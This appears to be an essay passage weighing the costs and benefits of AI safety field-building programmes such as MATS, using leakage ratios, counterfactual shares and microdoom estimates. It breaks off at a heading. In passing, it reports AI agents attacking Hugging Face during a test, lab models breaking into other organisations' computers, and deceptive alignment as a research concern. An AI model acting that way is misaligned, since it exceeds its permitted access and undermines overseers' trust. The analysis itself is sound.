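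Habryka advised judging each field-building programme by what its graduates will have reason to do, since he expects some field-building to be extremely good and some extremely bad. He expects harm from programmes that mostly send people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves. He is more hopeful about programmes whose graduates have reason to help others understand AI accurately. By this test, a fellowship that places most of its people at frontier labs deserves more suspicion than its leakage ratio alone would suggest.

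### Why alumni surveys miss the largest effects

The effects of a single founder like Hassabis could outweigh the work of hundreds of typical alumni, and those effects can last. Hassabis was still running DeepMind 16 years after Thiel's investment, and began handing over day-to-day control only in August 2026, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

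Surveys are bad at finding the few people who start major labs. If one MATS alumnus in a thousand did so, a random sample the size of the 2024 survey would have only about a 7% chance of including that person. Without the founder, the survey would show a reassuringly low rate of leakage to capabilities work. Even a survey that included the founder would count them the same as a junior engineer working on capabilities.

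An alumni survey would also leave out people who were never students, such as Hassabis, who found an investor through the community, and Altman, who says that one of its writers influenced him. It would understate extreme benefits too. Marius Hobbhahn would count as one safety worker, although he founded Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for deception, after attending MATS in early 2023.

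## How much harm does a leaver do, and when does it cancel the good of those who stay?

Someone with apparent access to MATS's records reported that eight alumni work in safety for each one in capabilities. Whether that is a good result depends on how much safety work each capabilities researcher undoes. If each undoes the work of more than eight safety researchers, a programme with that ratio does more harm than good. Nobody has measured this, but a few people who do field-building have published guesses, and all of them think a typical leaver does much less harm than a typical stayer does good.

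### The basic calculation

Let *b* be the good that one added safety researcher does and *h* the harm that one added capabilities researcher does, in the same units. If a programme sends *S* people into safety and *C* into capabilities, its net effect is:

*Sb* − *Ch*

The programme does net good when *h*/*b* is smaller than its leakage ratio, *S*/*C*. If that ratio is 8 to 1, each leaver would have to do more than eight times as much harm as each stayer does good for the programme to do net harm.

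People in the field usually turn the fraction over and talk about *b*/*h*, the break-even ratio. This is the number of added capabilities researchers who would cancel the good of one added safety researcher. Multiplying the two ratios shows how wrong the guesses could be before the answer changed:

margin = (*S* ÷ *C*) × (*b* ÷ *h*)

A margin above 1 means the programme does net good. Suppose the break-even ratio is 10. If eight stayers each do 1 unit of good and the one leaver does 0.1 units of harm, the good is 80 times the harm.

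### Guesses at the break-even ratio

In 2023 MATS estimated that one more median scholar working on safety is worth 5 to 10 more median capabilities researchers. The estimate comes from a post, attributed to Ryan Kidd, on how the programme avoids training people for capabilities work. His reasons were that most capabilities researchers do "pointless stuff like image generation" and that safety has more valuable problems that are still easy to solve.

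The problem with the first reason is that MATS's own leavers are probably not median capabilities researchers. The programme selects strongly for technical skill and gives people months of practice with language models. Someone with that training who helps a frontier lab build its next model probably speeds up the race much more than someone who improves an image generator.

The second reason gets weaker as the field grows. By the public tally, the workforce almost tripled between 2022 and 2025, and it has presumably solved some of the easy problems, but new ones have also appeared. Kidd pointed out in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution that researchers could not run interesting experiments on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a judge, until models were good enough to argue.

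The commenter who reported the 8 to 1 ratio in 2026 thought the break-even ratio was probably closer to 100, though 10 wasn't crazy. The commenter gave no reason for the higher number. Perhaps so many people and so much money had gone into capabilities by then that one more researcher made less difference.

The third guess rests on a similar idea. *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023) is a forum post by someone who had helped set up AI safety student groups at MIT. ("EA CB" is community building for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible.) The post argues that excitement about AGI was already so high that student groups could add little to it, so they might produce more than ten capabilities researchers for each safety researcher and still do good, though the writer added "not sure".

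The same post warns that writing and field-building about alignment may have done more for capabilities than for alignment up to then. Its high break-even ratio is therefore a claim about recruits from 2023 onwards and should not be applied to people who joined the field in 2010.

A commenter on the post guessed that student groups produced about 20 units of safety research for each unit of capabilities research, with a range of 10 to 50, reasoning that these groups rarely attract students who weren't already interested in AI. Others expected a worse ratio. One knew people who had gone through safety groups, couldn't or wouldn't find safety jobs, and ended up in capabilities. Another had heard MATS participants half-joke that they would have to move to capabilities work too. The ratio later reported for MATS was 8 to 1, which is below the guessed range, although MATS teaches more advanced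 skills than student groups do.

At 8 to 1, break-even ratios of 5, 10 and 100 give margins of 40, 80 and 800. Those margins are comfortable, but the break-even ratios come from people who run training programmes or student groups, who know the field well and also have a reason to believe their work does good. None of them calculated the ratio from data.

### People who would have been there anyway

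The basic calculation gives a programme credit for every alumnus in safety and blames it for every alumnus in capabilities. Some of both groups would have ended up in the same place without it. Let *s* be the counterfactual share for safety roles, the fraction of people in them who would not have held such a role without the programme, and let *c* be the same fraction for capabilities roles. The margin becomes:

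margin = (*s* ÷ *c*) × (*S* ÷ *C*) × (*b* ÷ *h*)

If the two shares are equal, they cancel and nothing changes. The margin shrinks only if the programme matters more to the careers of its leavers than to those of its stayers. With a leakage ratio of 8 and a break-even ratio of 10, it shrinks like this:

| Safety workers who owe their role to the programme (*s*) | Capabilities workers who owe their role to it (*c*) | Margin |
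|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 80 |
| 50% | 100% | 40 |
| 30% | 100% | 24 |
| 5% | 100% | 4 |
| 1.25% | 100% | 1 |

The whole margin would disappear only if the programme were responsible for every leaver but just one in 80 of those who stay. That seems very unlikely, but some evidence puts *s* well below 100%.

MATS asked the 63 scholars in its winter 2023–24 programme what they would most likely have done then if MATS had not existed. Twenty-four per cent would have done independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% with one, so more than a third would have worked on alignment anyway. Another 21% would have worked on something else at a technology company, and 13% would have taken classes. One scholar expected to do similar research with less mentorship. Another would have gone to a rival fellowship or, failing that, back to a PhD.

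These answers cover a single winter. An independent researcher with no mentor might have given up by the summer, and then MATS could still deserve credit for that person's career. A student who would have taken classes might have entered the field a year later anyway, and then MATS deserves credit for only that year.

That difference can be large. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% said a publication of theirs possibly or probably would not have existed without the programme, which suggests a big effect. But 14% said MATS had sped up a publication by one to six months, and 10% said by more than six months. If a programme only brings a ten-year safety career forward by six months, it adds a twentieth of a career, equivalent to an *s* of 5%. In the worst case for leavers, that cuts the margin from 80 to 4.

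Training also takes time from people already in the field. In the winter programme, 95% of mentors said that an additional scholar would take time from their own projects. An estimate of the good a new researcher does should therefore subtract the research the mentor would have done. But mentors also benefited from the programme, and the benefits they mentioned most often included gaining mentoring experience and advancing their own projects.

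There is less evidence about *c*. Kidd argues that most scholars would have worked in AI or machine learning anyway, which suggests that *c* is low and the margin is therefore larger. But "working in AI" covers a wide range of jobs. Someone who would have built fraud detectors for a bank but instead joins a frontier lab's pretraining team after MATS has moved from fairly harmless work to the most worrying kind. Counting that person as someone who would have worked in AI anyway leaves out most of the harm.

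### What the career survey can show about influence

The largest source of data on what brings people into the field is Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, in which 60% of respondents named something its team had funded as a main influence. Respondents wrote in their answers without a list to choose from, which makes the result more impressive. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, university groups came first with 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20% and effective altruism conferences with 12%. Only six people, or 2%, named MATS.

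MATS was less than two years old at the start of 2023, so its low score partly reflects how few alumni it had. Still, the results suggest that students often choose this path well before they receive any research training. A training programme that takes credit for its alumni's whole careers may be counting the earlier influence of a student group or a book as its own.

A main influence also isn't always a necessary one. Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, studied machine learning to prepare for safety work, won a research grant in 2022 and attended MATS in 2023. Each of those steps could be credited with producing a safety researcher. If every programme reported its value of *s* for people like him, the shares would add up to more than one per person.

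The survey is weakest on the people who matter most here, those who left to do capabilities work, because it covered people in or near the field and leavers had little chance of being included. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose acknowledges the same problem with a similar survey from 2020. About 200 people took part, and the funder had mostly invited people whom it or its advisers knew and expected to have valuable careers. Rose describes the result as "primarily data about success stories", with very little about people who started down the path and then left it.

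So the survey supports a fairly high value of *s* for field-building as a whole but provides almost no evidence about *c*. If half of the 60% would have entered the field without a funded programme, *s* would be about 30%. The margin would then be 24 even if every leaver went because of field-building.

### How several modest corrections add up

Several corrections together can remove a margin of 80, though none so far does so alone. If leavers tend to join frontier labs and do ten times as much harm as the median capabilities researcher Kidd had in mind, the margin falls to 8. If the next person to enter safety also does a third as much good as the median scholar, it falls to about 2.7. If, in addition, the programme is responsible for 30% of its safety workers and 60% of its leavers, it falls to 1.3.

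I have no data for any of those three guesses, and neither does anyone else.

The result also depends heavily on the starting break-even ratio. If that ratio is 100, the same corrections leave a margin of 13.

Some people would count part of the safety work as harm. In the discussion of the 8 to 1 figure, one commenter worried about methods that make today's models behave well but won't hold for much more capable ones. Such methods may speed up capabilities and contribute little to the harder problem, so the commenter would count the people who develop them on the capabilities side. The commenter once believed an extreme version of this argument but no longer does. If 30 of the 89 stayers worked on such methods, the ratio would fall from 89:11 to 59:41, or about 1.4 to 1. With a break-even ratio of 10, the margin would still be 14.

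Leavers may also do less harm than other capabilities researchers because they know more about safety, and so may be quicker to change course if the evidence of danger grows. Another commenter expected this to be good on balance, but recognised that leavers could use what they learned about safety to build better models.

### Credit for keeping people out of capabilities work

A programme also deserves credit for anyone it diverts from capabilities into safety. If *d* is the share of stayers who would otherwise have done capabilities work, the net effect is:

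*sSb* − *cCh* + *dSh*

If the programme has 80 stayers and 10 leavers, and *s* and *c* are both 50%, it has added 40 people to safety and five to capabilities. If 10% of the stayers would otherwise have done capabilities work, it has also removed eight people from capabilities, so the number of capabilities researchers falls by three. The programme then does good no matter how harmful capabilities work is.

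With *b* at 1 and *h* at 0.1, the credit for those eight people is 0.8 units, compared with 40 for the added safety work. Diversion therefore matters little to anyone who accepts the published break-even ratios. It matters most to people who think capabilities work is extremely harmful, who would otherwise have the strongest reason to oppose the programme.

Of the winter scholars, 21% would have worked at a technology company, which gives a rough idea of how large *d* could be. If a third of them would have done capabilities work, *d* would be 7%. The programme would then have kept between five and six people out of capabilities work, roughly cancelling the five it added. But one scholar who mentioned a research job at an AI lab said it may not have been realistic, and another expected an ordinary software job. A lab that loses a recruit can also hire the next candidate, which reduces both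 the good done by diversion and the harm done by leakage.

### Does adding people to both sides help?

Defenders of field-building sometimes argue that it improves the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers even if some trainees go into capabilities work. One commenter imagined 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a ratio of 10 to 1. If MATS added 500 people to each side, the ratio would fall to 7 to 1 (10,500 to 1,500). The commenter made up these numbers and considered an even split very pessimistic, so by this argument the real split should improve the ratio more.

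The argument works in one simple model. Suppose dangerous AI arrives after capabilities researchers have done 100,000 person-years of work. With 10,000 capabilities researchers, that takes ten years, during which 1,000 safety researchers do 10,000 person-years of work. After the expansion, dangerous AI arrives in about nine and a half years, but 1,500 safety researchers have done nearly 14,300 person-years of work by then. If all that matters is how much safety research people finish before dangerous AI arrives, the expansion has helped.

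It has also brought the deadline forward by almost six months. Legislatures, courts and the public need calendar time to respond to a new technology, and an extra 500 safety researchers may not make them much faster. Some research also has to happen in sequence, because one result determines the next experiment. MATS itself wrote that slower, more careful serial research seems prudent if powerful AI is further away.

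The flaw is obvious in a larger expansion. Adding 10,000 people to each side produces 20,000 capabilities researchers and 11,000 safety researchers. The ratio improves to less than 2 to 1, but the world has five years to prepare instead of ten. Adding the same number to two unequal groups always brings their ratio closer to 1, whatever those people do.

Judging programmes by this ratio is also circular. If there are ten people in capabilities for every one in safety, any programme that sends more than one person into safety for every ten it sends into capabilities will improve the ratio. This sets the break-even ratio at 10 only because that is the field's current ratio. A reply to the 2023 post on student groups did much the same with a ratio of 20 to 1. If harm depends on absolute speed, sending 500 people to each side does good only when *h* is smaller than *b*, and we can't work out whether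 it is from the sizes of the two workforces.

They do offer some support for it. One more person may well find more useful work in a field of 1,000 than in a field of 10,000, unless the smaller field is small because its problems are hard to make progress on. The flaw also matters much less at the leakage ratio reported for MATS. In the same model, 400 people in safety and 50 in capabilities bring the deadline forward by about 18 days and increase the safety work done by 39%.

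### Rare large harms

All of these sums assume a typical leaver, but a person who starts a frontier lab, as several people close to the safety community did, could do far more harm. If 89 of 100 trainees stay and 11 leave, with *b* at 1 and *h* at 0.1, the stayers do 89 units of good and the leavers do 1.1 units of harm, for a gain of 87.9. Suppose each trainee also has a small chance of founding a company that does enormous harm. The table shows how high that chance must be to cancel the gain.

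| Harm that the founder does | Chance per trainee that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| 100 units | 0.9%, or 1 in 114 |
| 1,000 units | 0.09%, or 1 in about 1,140 |
| 10,000 units | 0.009%, or 1 in about 11,400 |

If each member of the 2025 safety workforce did one unit of good, a leaver who did 1,000 units of harm would cancel roughly all of it. That figure may be too high for someone who founds a frontier AI company today, when so many other people are building frontier models. It should also include only the harm that would not have happened without the programme, since someone able to start such a company might have done so anyway.

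A good track record offers limited reassurance. If each of MATS's 446 alumni had a 0.09% chance of becoming such a founder, there would be about a two in three chance that none of them had. The programme could therefore be doing no net good on average even if its records contained only successful safety researchers and a few ordinary leavers.

The sum should also include rare large benefits. MATS believes most of its expected impact comes from a small number of exceptional people. In the winter 2023–24 programme, mentors judged that 16% of the 56 scholars they evaluated could found a safety research organisation within a year. An alumnus told MATS that Apollo Research would not exist without it. If one trainee in a hundred starts an organisation that does 100 units of good, the gain from the group rises to about 188 units, and the chance of a harmful founder would have to exceed 0.19% to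 cancel that gain.

It is hard to tell at interview whether someone would start a safety organisation or a frontier lab. A programme looking for people who could start a safety organisation selects for ambition, technical judgement and an ability to raise money, and starting a frontier lab takes the same traits.

### When AI systems do more of the research

AI systems that can do research change both *b* and *h*. If directing a team of AI agents makes every researcher ten times as productive, the good and the harm both grow tenfold and the margin stays the same. But a leaver at a frontier lab may gain more than a stayer at a non-profit, because the leaver probably has better models and more computing power. If agents make the leaver 20 times as productive and the stayer four times, a margin of 80 falls to 16.

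Coding agents could also replace people instead of helping them. Kidd's programme calls researchers who develop an existing idea through repeated experiments "iterators". According to The Cognitive Revolution, safety organisations have wanted iterators most, but this is starting to change as coding agents make the engineering easier. An iterator whom an agent can replace would add little to either a safety team or a capabilities team, so leakage would do less harm.

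For other people, *b* could rise sharply. Kidd says much of the field's money and effort now goes towards building an AI system that speeds up alignment research more than it speeds up capabilities research. If it worked, it could do decades of technical work in a short time, and the researchers who built and checked it would be extremely valuable. His interviewer found the plan uncomfortably close to letting AI improve itself. An agent that runs alignment experiments well can probably run other experiments too, so a researcher who improves it might contribute to capabilities without leaving safety.

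By January 2026, when Kidd gave the interview, he had become more confident that people could get useful work out of AI systems before seeing obvious signs of dangerous deception. Six months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The attack makes relying on agents for safety research look riskier and strengthens the case for having people who can supervise them, though it doesn't show that agents are useless for this research.

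Newcomers also have less time to become useful. One commenter guessed that half of them would always lag behind the best AI systems at research, and would already put less effort into recruiting people at the earliest stages. Someone who manages a group of AI agents but knows little about AI safety could soon be replaced by another agent. A defender of field-building replied that many people, including some university students, start doing useful work within a year of getting involved.

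The commenter agreed that the argument applies much less to policy and communications. An official who understands AI may become more valuable as AI systems improve, and few frontier labs would hire that person to train a model. If so, automation strengthens the case for training people to advise governments, and makes the value of another research fellowship harder to predict.

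## What good does a large safety workforce do apart from its research?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in 2026 that very little of safety workers' impact comes from their research. He attributes most of their impact to helping people understand AI, and some to tools for coordination.

Habryka considers most current alignment research useless, but he says his claim doesn't rest on that, because most work in any field is useless. He would still invest in a few neglected approaches. He complains that when he points to one, people often attach its name to something else to attract recruits and money or fend off political attacks.

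Habryka runs a forum for public discussion, so he is judging his own kind of work favourably. One commenter objected that newcomers who can't contribute to research will struggle to get started in any role, because experienced people gain little from working with them. If so, research skill is partly a requirement for getting into the other work.

If Habryka is right, the field is training people for the wrong jobs, since most of its fellowships are in research. Some research fellows will go on to do other things, as the founder of Apollo Research did.

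His account leaves out influence inside the frontier labs. A reply in the same discussion, probably also his, says it is a plus that recent recruitment will produce few new lab employees. Other people value safety staff at the labs because such staff can pressure their employers or resign in public.

### Public and political understanding

Few legislators employ anyone who can assess a technical claim about AI. A safety worker who has studied the subject for years can brief them, testify at hearings and help draft bills. That way, when something alarming happens, politicians already have an explanation for it and some idea of what to do.

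The best example so far is from September 2026, when dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action after several people at Anthropic warned that AI could end humanity (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Representative Ted Lieu already had a bipartisan bill that would make developers build a "kill switch" into their AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

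Lawmakers and their staff also still have much to learn about AI. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender that it "would be a waste" for staff to learn about AI extensively when a new select committee could do it for them. The same lawmaker thought the main warning was wrong, and said that people who bring extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. So sending more people to repeat such predictions might achieve little with this lawmaker.

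Politicians might also have started worrying about AI without the safety community's help. A commenter on the forum post *the ai people have been right a lot* argues that AI would probably have developed in much the same way without the safety movement, and points out that government statements seemed to dwell on deepfake pornography and lost jobs, which suggests that officials had their own reasons to act. That is a fair reading of those statements, but it fits September 2026 less well, because members of Congress were then responding to warnings about extinction, which the safety community had been giving for more than a decade. However, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only two months earlier, and people could find that worrying without any theory of superintelligence.

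A few people can attract most of the public attention. The Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that one researcher's posts in September reached more than 100 million people overnight. A thousand ordinary safety workers giving talks would reach far fewer.

Explaining the details to legislators takes more people. One forum writer, working mainly from organisations' public websites, estimated that the United States had fewer than 60 full-time advocates on AI governance, and about three researchers for each advocate. That is roughly one advocate for every nine members of Congress, not counting state legislatures or city councils. This benefit depends more on what safety workers do than on how many there are, because moving about 5% of the field's 2025 workforce into advocacy would add 60 advocates and double the number. The forum writer recommends a similar shift, with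 as many academic researchers as possible switching to advocacy.

### Pressure inside companies

Frontier labs compete for researchers and would struggle to replace many of them at once, so employees can sometimes force a company to change course. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. The staff had overruled a board whose job was to put the company's mission ahead of profit, so employee pressure does not always favour caution. The hope is that safety staff will make their colleagues worried enough to use this power to slow a dangerous project.

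Persuading colleagues may already be part of a safety researcher's job. One forum writer had the impression that people on DeepMind's alignment teams mostly wanted to get others at the company to take alignment seriously. A researcher who replied was surprised by this, but said they might once have described nearly all their work on one topic as convincing other people that the problem was real.

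The largest public action by lab employees since then is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter of 28 July. It had 1,134 signatories that day, all at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The total soon passed 1,200.

The signatories wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

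Many of them were senior. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count from the first evening:

| Company | Signatories | Share of employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
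| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Nobody has published how many of the signatories did safety work. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes safety researchers as "well represented" but gives no figure. Glass.ai's estimate of 119 safety staff at Anthropic puts a rough limit on the number from that company. If all 119 signed, the other 427 Anthropic signatories, or 78%, did other work. Even if Anthropic had twice as many safety staff, at least 56% of its signatories would have worked outside safety.

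So a letter like this doesn't need signatures from the safety workforce. Safety staff may still have helped by persuading others to sign, which could explain the higher rate of signing at Anthropic. The rate could also be higher because Anthropic hires people who are already worried, or because employees find it easier to sign a letter that their chief executive has signed. The Decoder reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. A few organisers may have contributed more to it than hundreds of safety researchers did.

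It is also unclear how much pressure the letter put on the labs. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Staff who wanted to push their employers would have asked for something the employers didn't want to give. In an earlier letter that came closer to this, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI urged their companies to keep refusing Pentagon demands to use AI for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Many engineers who have never thought much about superintelligence worry about those issues.

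The July letter may even have improved the labs' standing. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter in statements to CNN. They gave up little by doing so, because the letter asked only the government to act. A legislator who heard that a lab's own staff and chief executive wanted a way to slow down might conclude that the lab was behaving as responsibly as the race allowed.

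Nate Soares of MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, thought the letter played down the danger. He objected to its call for time to "develop security measures" because the phrase suggests that ordinary precautions could contain a self-improving superintelligence. In thezvi's view, the vague wording was deliberate and correct, since it let people sign without agreeing on how bad the risks were. Some signatories had doubts, including Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought that deliberately slowing AI might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction. The wording probably won signatures, but it also let politicians read the letter without learning that some signatories feared for human survival.

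Amodei called for a worldwide slowdown in September, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis agreed with him, according to The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*. President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed such concerns. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that the US government has also dismissed calls for global governance of AI.

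The letter's clearest effect was probably to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed, meaning that everyone in the industry would know that everyone else knew it too. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave this as his reason for signing. An executive who wants to slow down has less to fear from saying so after more than a thousand people at rival labs have said something similar. Not every sign of caution that summer was due to the letter, though. Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause training.

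Hiring more safety staff would directly add little to this kind of pressure. If Anthropic doubled the safety staff of 119 that Glass.ai counted, the new hires would add at most 119 signatures, or about 2% of its employees. The case for a larger team depends on how many colleagues each new member persuades, which nobody has measured.

### Warning by resignation

Someone who resigns from a lab in protest gives up money and a position that many people want, so outsiders have good reason to think the person is sincere. Former employees can also speak more freely than current ones, unless a contract forbids it.

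In 2024 such contracts were a serious obstacle. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI the same spring as Sutskever and Leike, refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. OpenAI released former employees from these agreements after the press reported on them. This may be the most useful result of the 2024 departures, because it made later warnings less financially risky, whereas the senators' letter to OpenAI led to no law.

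Mrinank Sharma led a team at Anthropic that researched safeguards against misuse. He resigned in February 2026 with a public letter saying that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and other crises. People shared the letter widely, but he accused Anthropic of nothing specific. No law or company policy appears to have changed because of the letter, and later that month Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

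Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 had a much larger effect. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He had been at Anthropic for only four months and left before any of his shares vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he was worried about what it would do as the pressure grew.

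The most influential resignation of the period came from a capabilities worker, the kind of employee field-builders try not to produce. Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he considered moving to a safety role but decided that even this "felt like being complicit in the race".

Safety workers helped Coxon. Before he left, Kokotajlo told him that quitting was the right decision. Then Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

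*Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) argues that Coxon succeeded where earlier critics had failed because of Hubinger's reply. A company can more easily dismiss what a former employee says than what the person it pays to study the problem says. But the article goes too far in saying that Congress ignored the earlier warnings, since the senators' 2024 letter responded to them. Coxon also had better timing, because both labs had just admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

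Hubinger's example shows that safety staff can give a warning without resigning. He also wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best", so some readers may have come to trust the company more. When a lab's senior staff admit they have no plan, the lab looks less safe but more honest, and legislators could respond to either impression.

Coxon's warning has so far drawn more attention than legislation. Congressional leaders showed little urgency, according to Solender, and the House had only four more days in session before the November elections. The News International reported a day later that three senators, including Ted Cruz, were backing a bill to let regulators block models that create catastrophic risks. That report is hard to reconcile with Solender's description of lawmakers who had barely begun to plan, and it needs confirmation.

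The response was more concrete in New York City, where the council's speaker, Julie Menin, invited Coxon to testify on 5 October. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after her office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. The council is considering a bill that would reduce what future leavers stand to lose by giving whistleblowers part of any fines resulting from their reports.

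A larger workforce contains more people who might resign with a public warning, but how much they add depends on how rare effective warnings are. If each of the 373 safety employees whom Glass.ai found had a 1% chance per year of leaving with a widely noticed warning, the chance of at least one such warning in a year would be 98%, and doubling the staff would raise it by only two percentage points. If each person's chance were 0.1%, doubling the staff would raise the chance of at least one warning in a year from 31% to 53%.

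The lower figure is probably more accurate for warnings that influence legislators, since only a few have in three years. That favours a larger workforce. But Coxon's case suggests that a worried pretraining researcher can be at least as persuasive as a safety researcher, and the labs employ far more people outside safety than in it. Each resignation also removes a concerned person from the lab.

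### People for government institutes, evaluators and new organisations

To check a lab's claims, a government needs people who can test the models themselves. Otherwise it has to rely on what the lab chooses to tell it. Training programmes increase the number of people who can do this work, so a government institute can hire without taking staff from an outside evaluator. In the best case, testers find a dangerous ability before a lab releases a model, and a regulator has the power to act on the finding.

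This benefit depends on headcount more directly than the others, because one tester can examine only so many models. In the 2025 tally, about 135 people worked at the British, European and American agencies, roughly 12% of the whole workforce. New laws could create a need for many more testers. The Business Times reports that one of the New York City bills would require third parties to validate some AI systems before anyone could deploy them in the city. With too few independent testers, the city might have to delay those systems or accept checks by people close to the labs.

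More trainees will not automatically fill these posts, because institutes have limited budgets and the worst shortages are of senior and operations staff. One field-builder wrote in 2026 that much of their effort was shifting towards policy researchers, middle managers, recruiters, and operations and communications staff. Another commenter expected donations from Anthropic's newly rich employees to make money easier to find than good people to spend it on.

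The new recruits would also have done other work if they hadn't switched. A commenter asked why someone with ten years' experience feeding the homeless should move to AI, and reported meeting dozens of people who felt pressured to do so. A defender of field-building replied that two doctors with strong public health backgrounds were now doing exceptional work on AI risk. Both could be right. An estimate of what a recruit adds should subtract the good that person would have done in their old job, which could be a lot for an experienced doctor.

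Apollo Research is an example of field-building leading to a new organisation. Somebody gave Marius Hobbhahn the book *Superintelligence*, and nearly eight years later he paused his doctorate to join MATS. There he concluded that deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to hide other aims, was the biggest problem in the field, and that nobody was building tests for it. He started Apollo to build them and has run it ever since.

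MATS provided only the last few months of that process. To get more people like Hobbhahn, a programme would have to wait for them or find people who had already done most of the preparation. He might have founded Apollo a little later without MATS, though at least one alumnus doubts it. Somebody else could eventually have noticed the same gap, since other evaluators were already testing models for dangerous abilities.

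Even so, founders like Hobbhahn are the best evidence that a few people can matter more than thousands of others. They are also a reason to train many people, because nobody can reliably tell in advance who will start a useful organisation. But the rest of the trainees need somewhere to work. If the people completing 2,300 fellowships in 2026 all had to find jobs at new organisations with 20 staff each, the field would need 115 of them, as many safety organisations as the 2025 tally found worldwide.

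## How can the costs and benefits be weighed together?

A funder deciding whether to train 100 more people for AI safety needs a common unit to compare outcomes as different as research papers, better-informed officials and laws that never passed. The funder also has to guess where the trainees will end up and what each will add there beyond what would have happened anyway. Where they end up matters because a job on a lab's safety team has downsides that a government job doesn't. Many of these guesses will be bad, so it makes sense to try several sets of them and see which guesses change the answer.

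### Choosing a unit

Costs and benefits are easiest to count in years of safety research. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, a 2023 model built for the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, uses the "quality-adjusted research year". This is a year of full-time work by a research scientist of average ability on a problem as relevant to safety as making AI systems hard to fool. A year on a problem ten times as relevant counts as ten, and a year of a PhD student's work counts as a tenth. The model's designers acknowledge that this unit gives no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists, so it can't measure the effect of a law that safety staff helped to pass, or of one that their presence helped a lab avoid.

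Counting months of delay would capture both of those laws, as well as the effect of someone who leaves safety work and speeds up capabilities, but a month isn't always worth the same. One forum writer argues that years close to the arrival of dangerous AI are more valuable than earlier ones, because people take the risk more seriously and safety research becomes more useful. If those later years are worth twice as much, six months gained then would make up for a year lost now. The measure would also miss research that makes AI safer without delaying it.

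The best unit is probably the change in the chance of catastrophe, because every cost and benefit can in principle be converted into it. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* calls a one-in-a-million change in that chance a microdoom. With 8 billion people alive, averting one roughly equals saving 8,000 lives. But nobody can observe a microdoom. Two people can agree about how much a project lowers the risk over the next few years and still disagree a hundredfold about how many microdooms it averts, if one expects the dangerous period to last a hundred times longer.

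The microdooms post also estimates what one more safety career achieves. One version assumes that a workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, with diminishing returns. Under that assumption, the next person averted 49 microdooms when the field had about 350 people, and would avert about 16 with the 1,100 people in the 2025 tally. Another version assumes that growth from 350 to 10,000 people would lower the risk by 10 percentage points, with each added person contributing equally, or 10 microdooms each. All of these versions assume that the workforce makes the world safer, so none could have produced a negative number.

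The harm done by people who leave for capabilities work can also be roughly estimated. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and a well-timed slowdown of five years would halve it, as another forum writer guessed. Each month of slowdown then averts about 1,700 microdooms. If dangerous AI arrives once 10,000 capabilities researchers have each done ten years of work, one extra researcher brings it forward by about a third of a day, which adds 20 microdooms. If an ordinary day of delay averts only a tenth as much risk as a well-timed one, the extra researcher adds 2 microdooms.

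Compared with 16 microdooms for a stayer, that gives a break-even ratio between 0.8 and 8, lower than most published guesses. At a leakage ratio of 8 to 1, the stayers would still do at least six times as much good as the leavers do harm. The true harm per leaver is probably lower, since progress in AI also depends on chips and money. But the published guesses depend heavily on delay being worth little.

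### What existing models leave out

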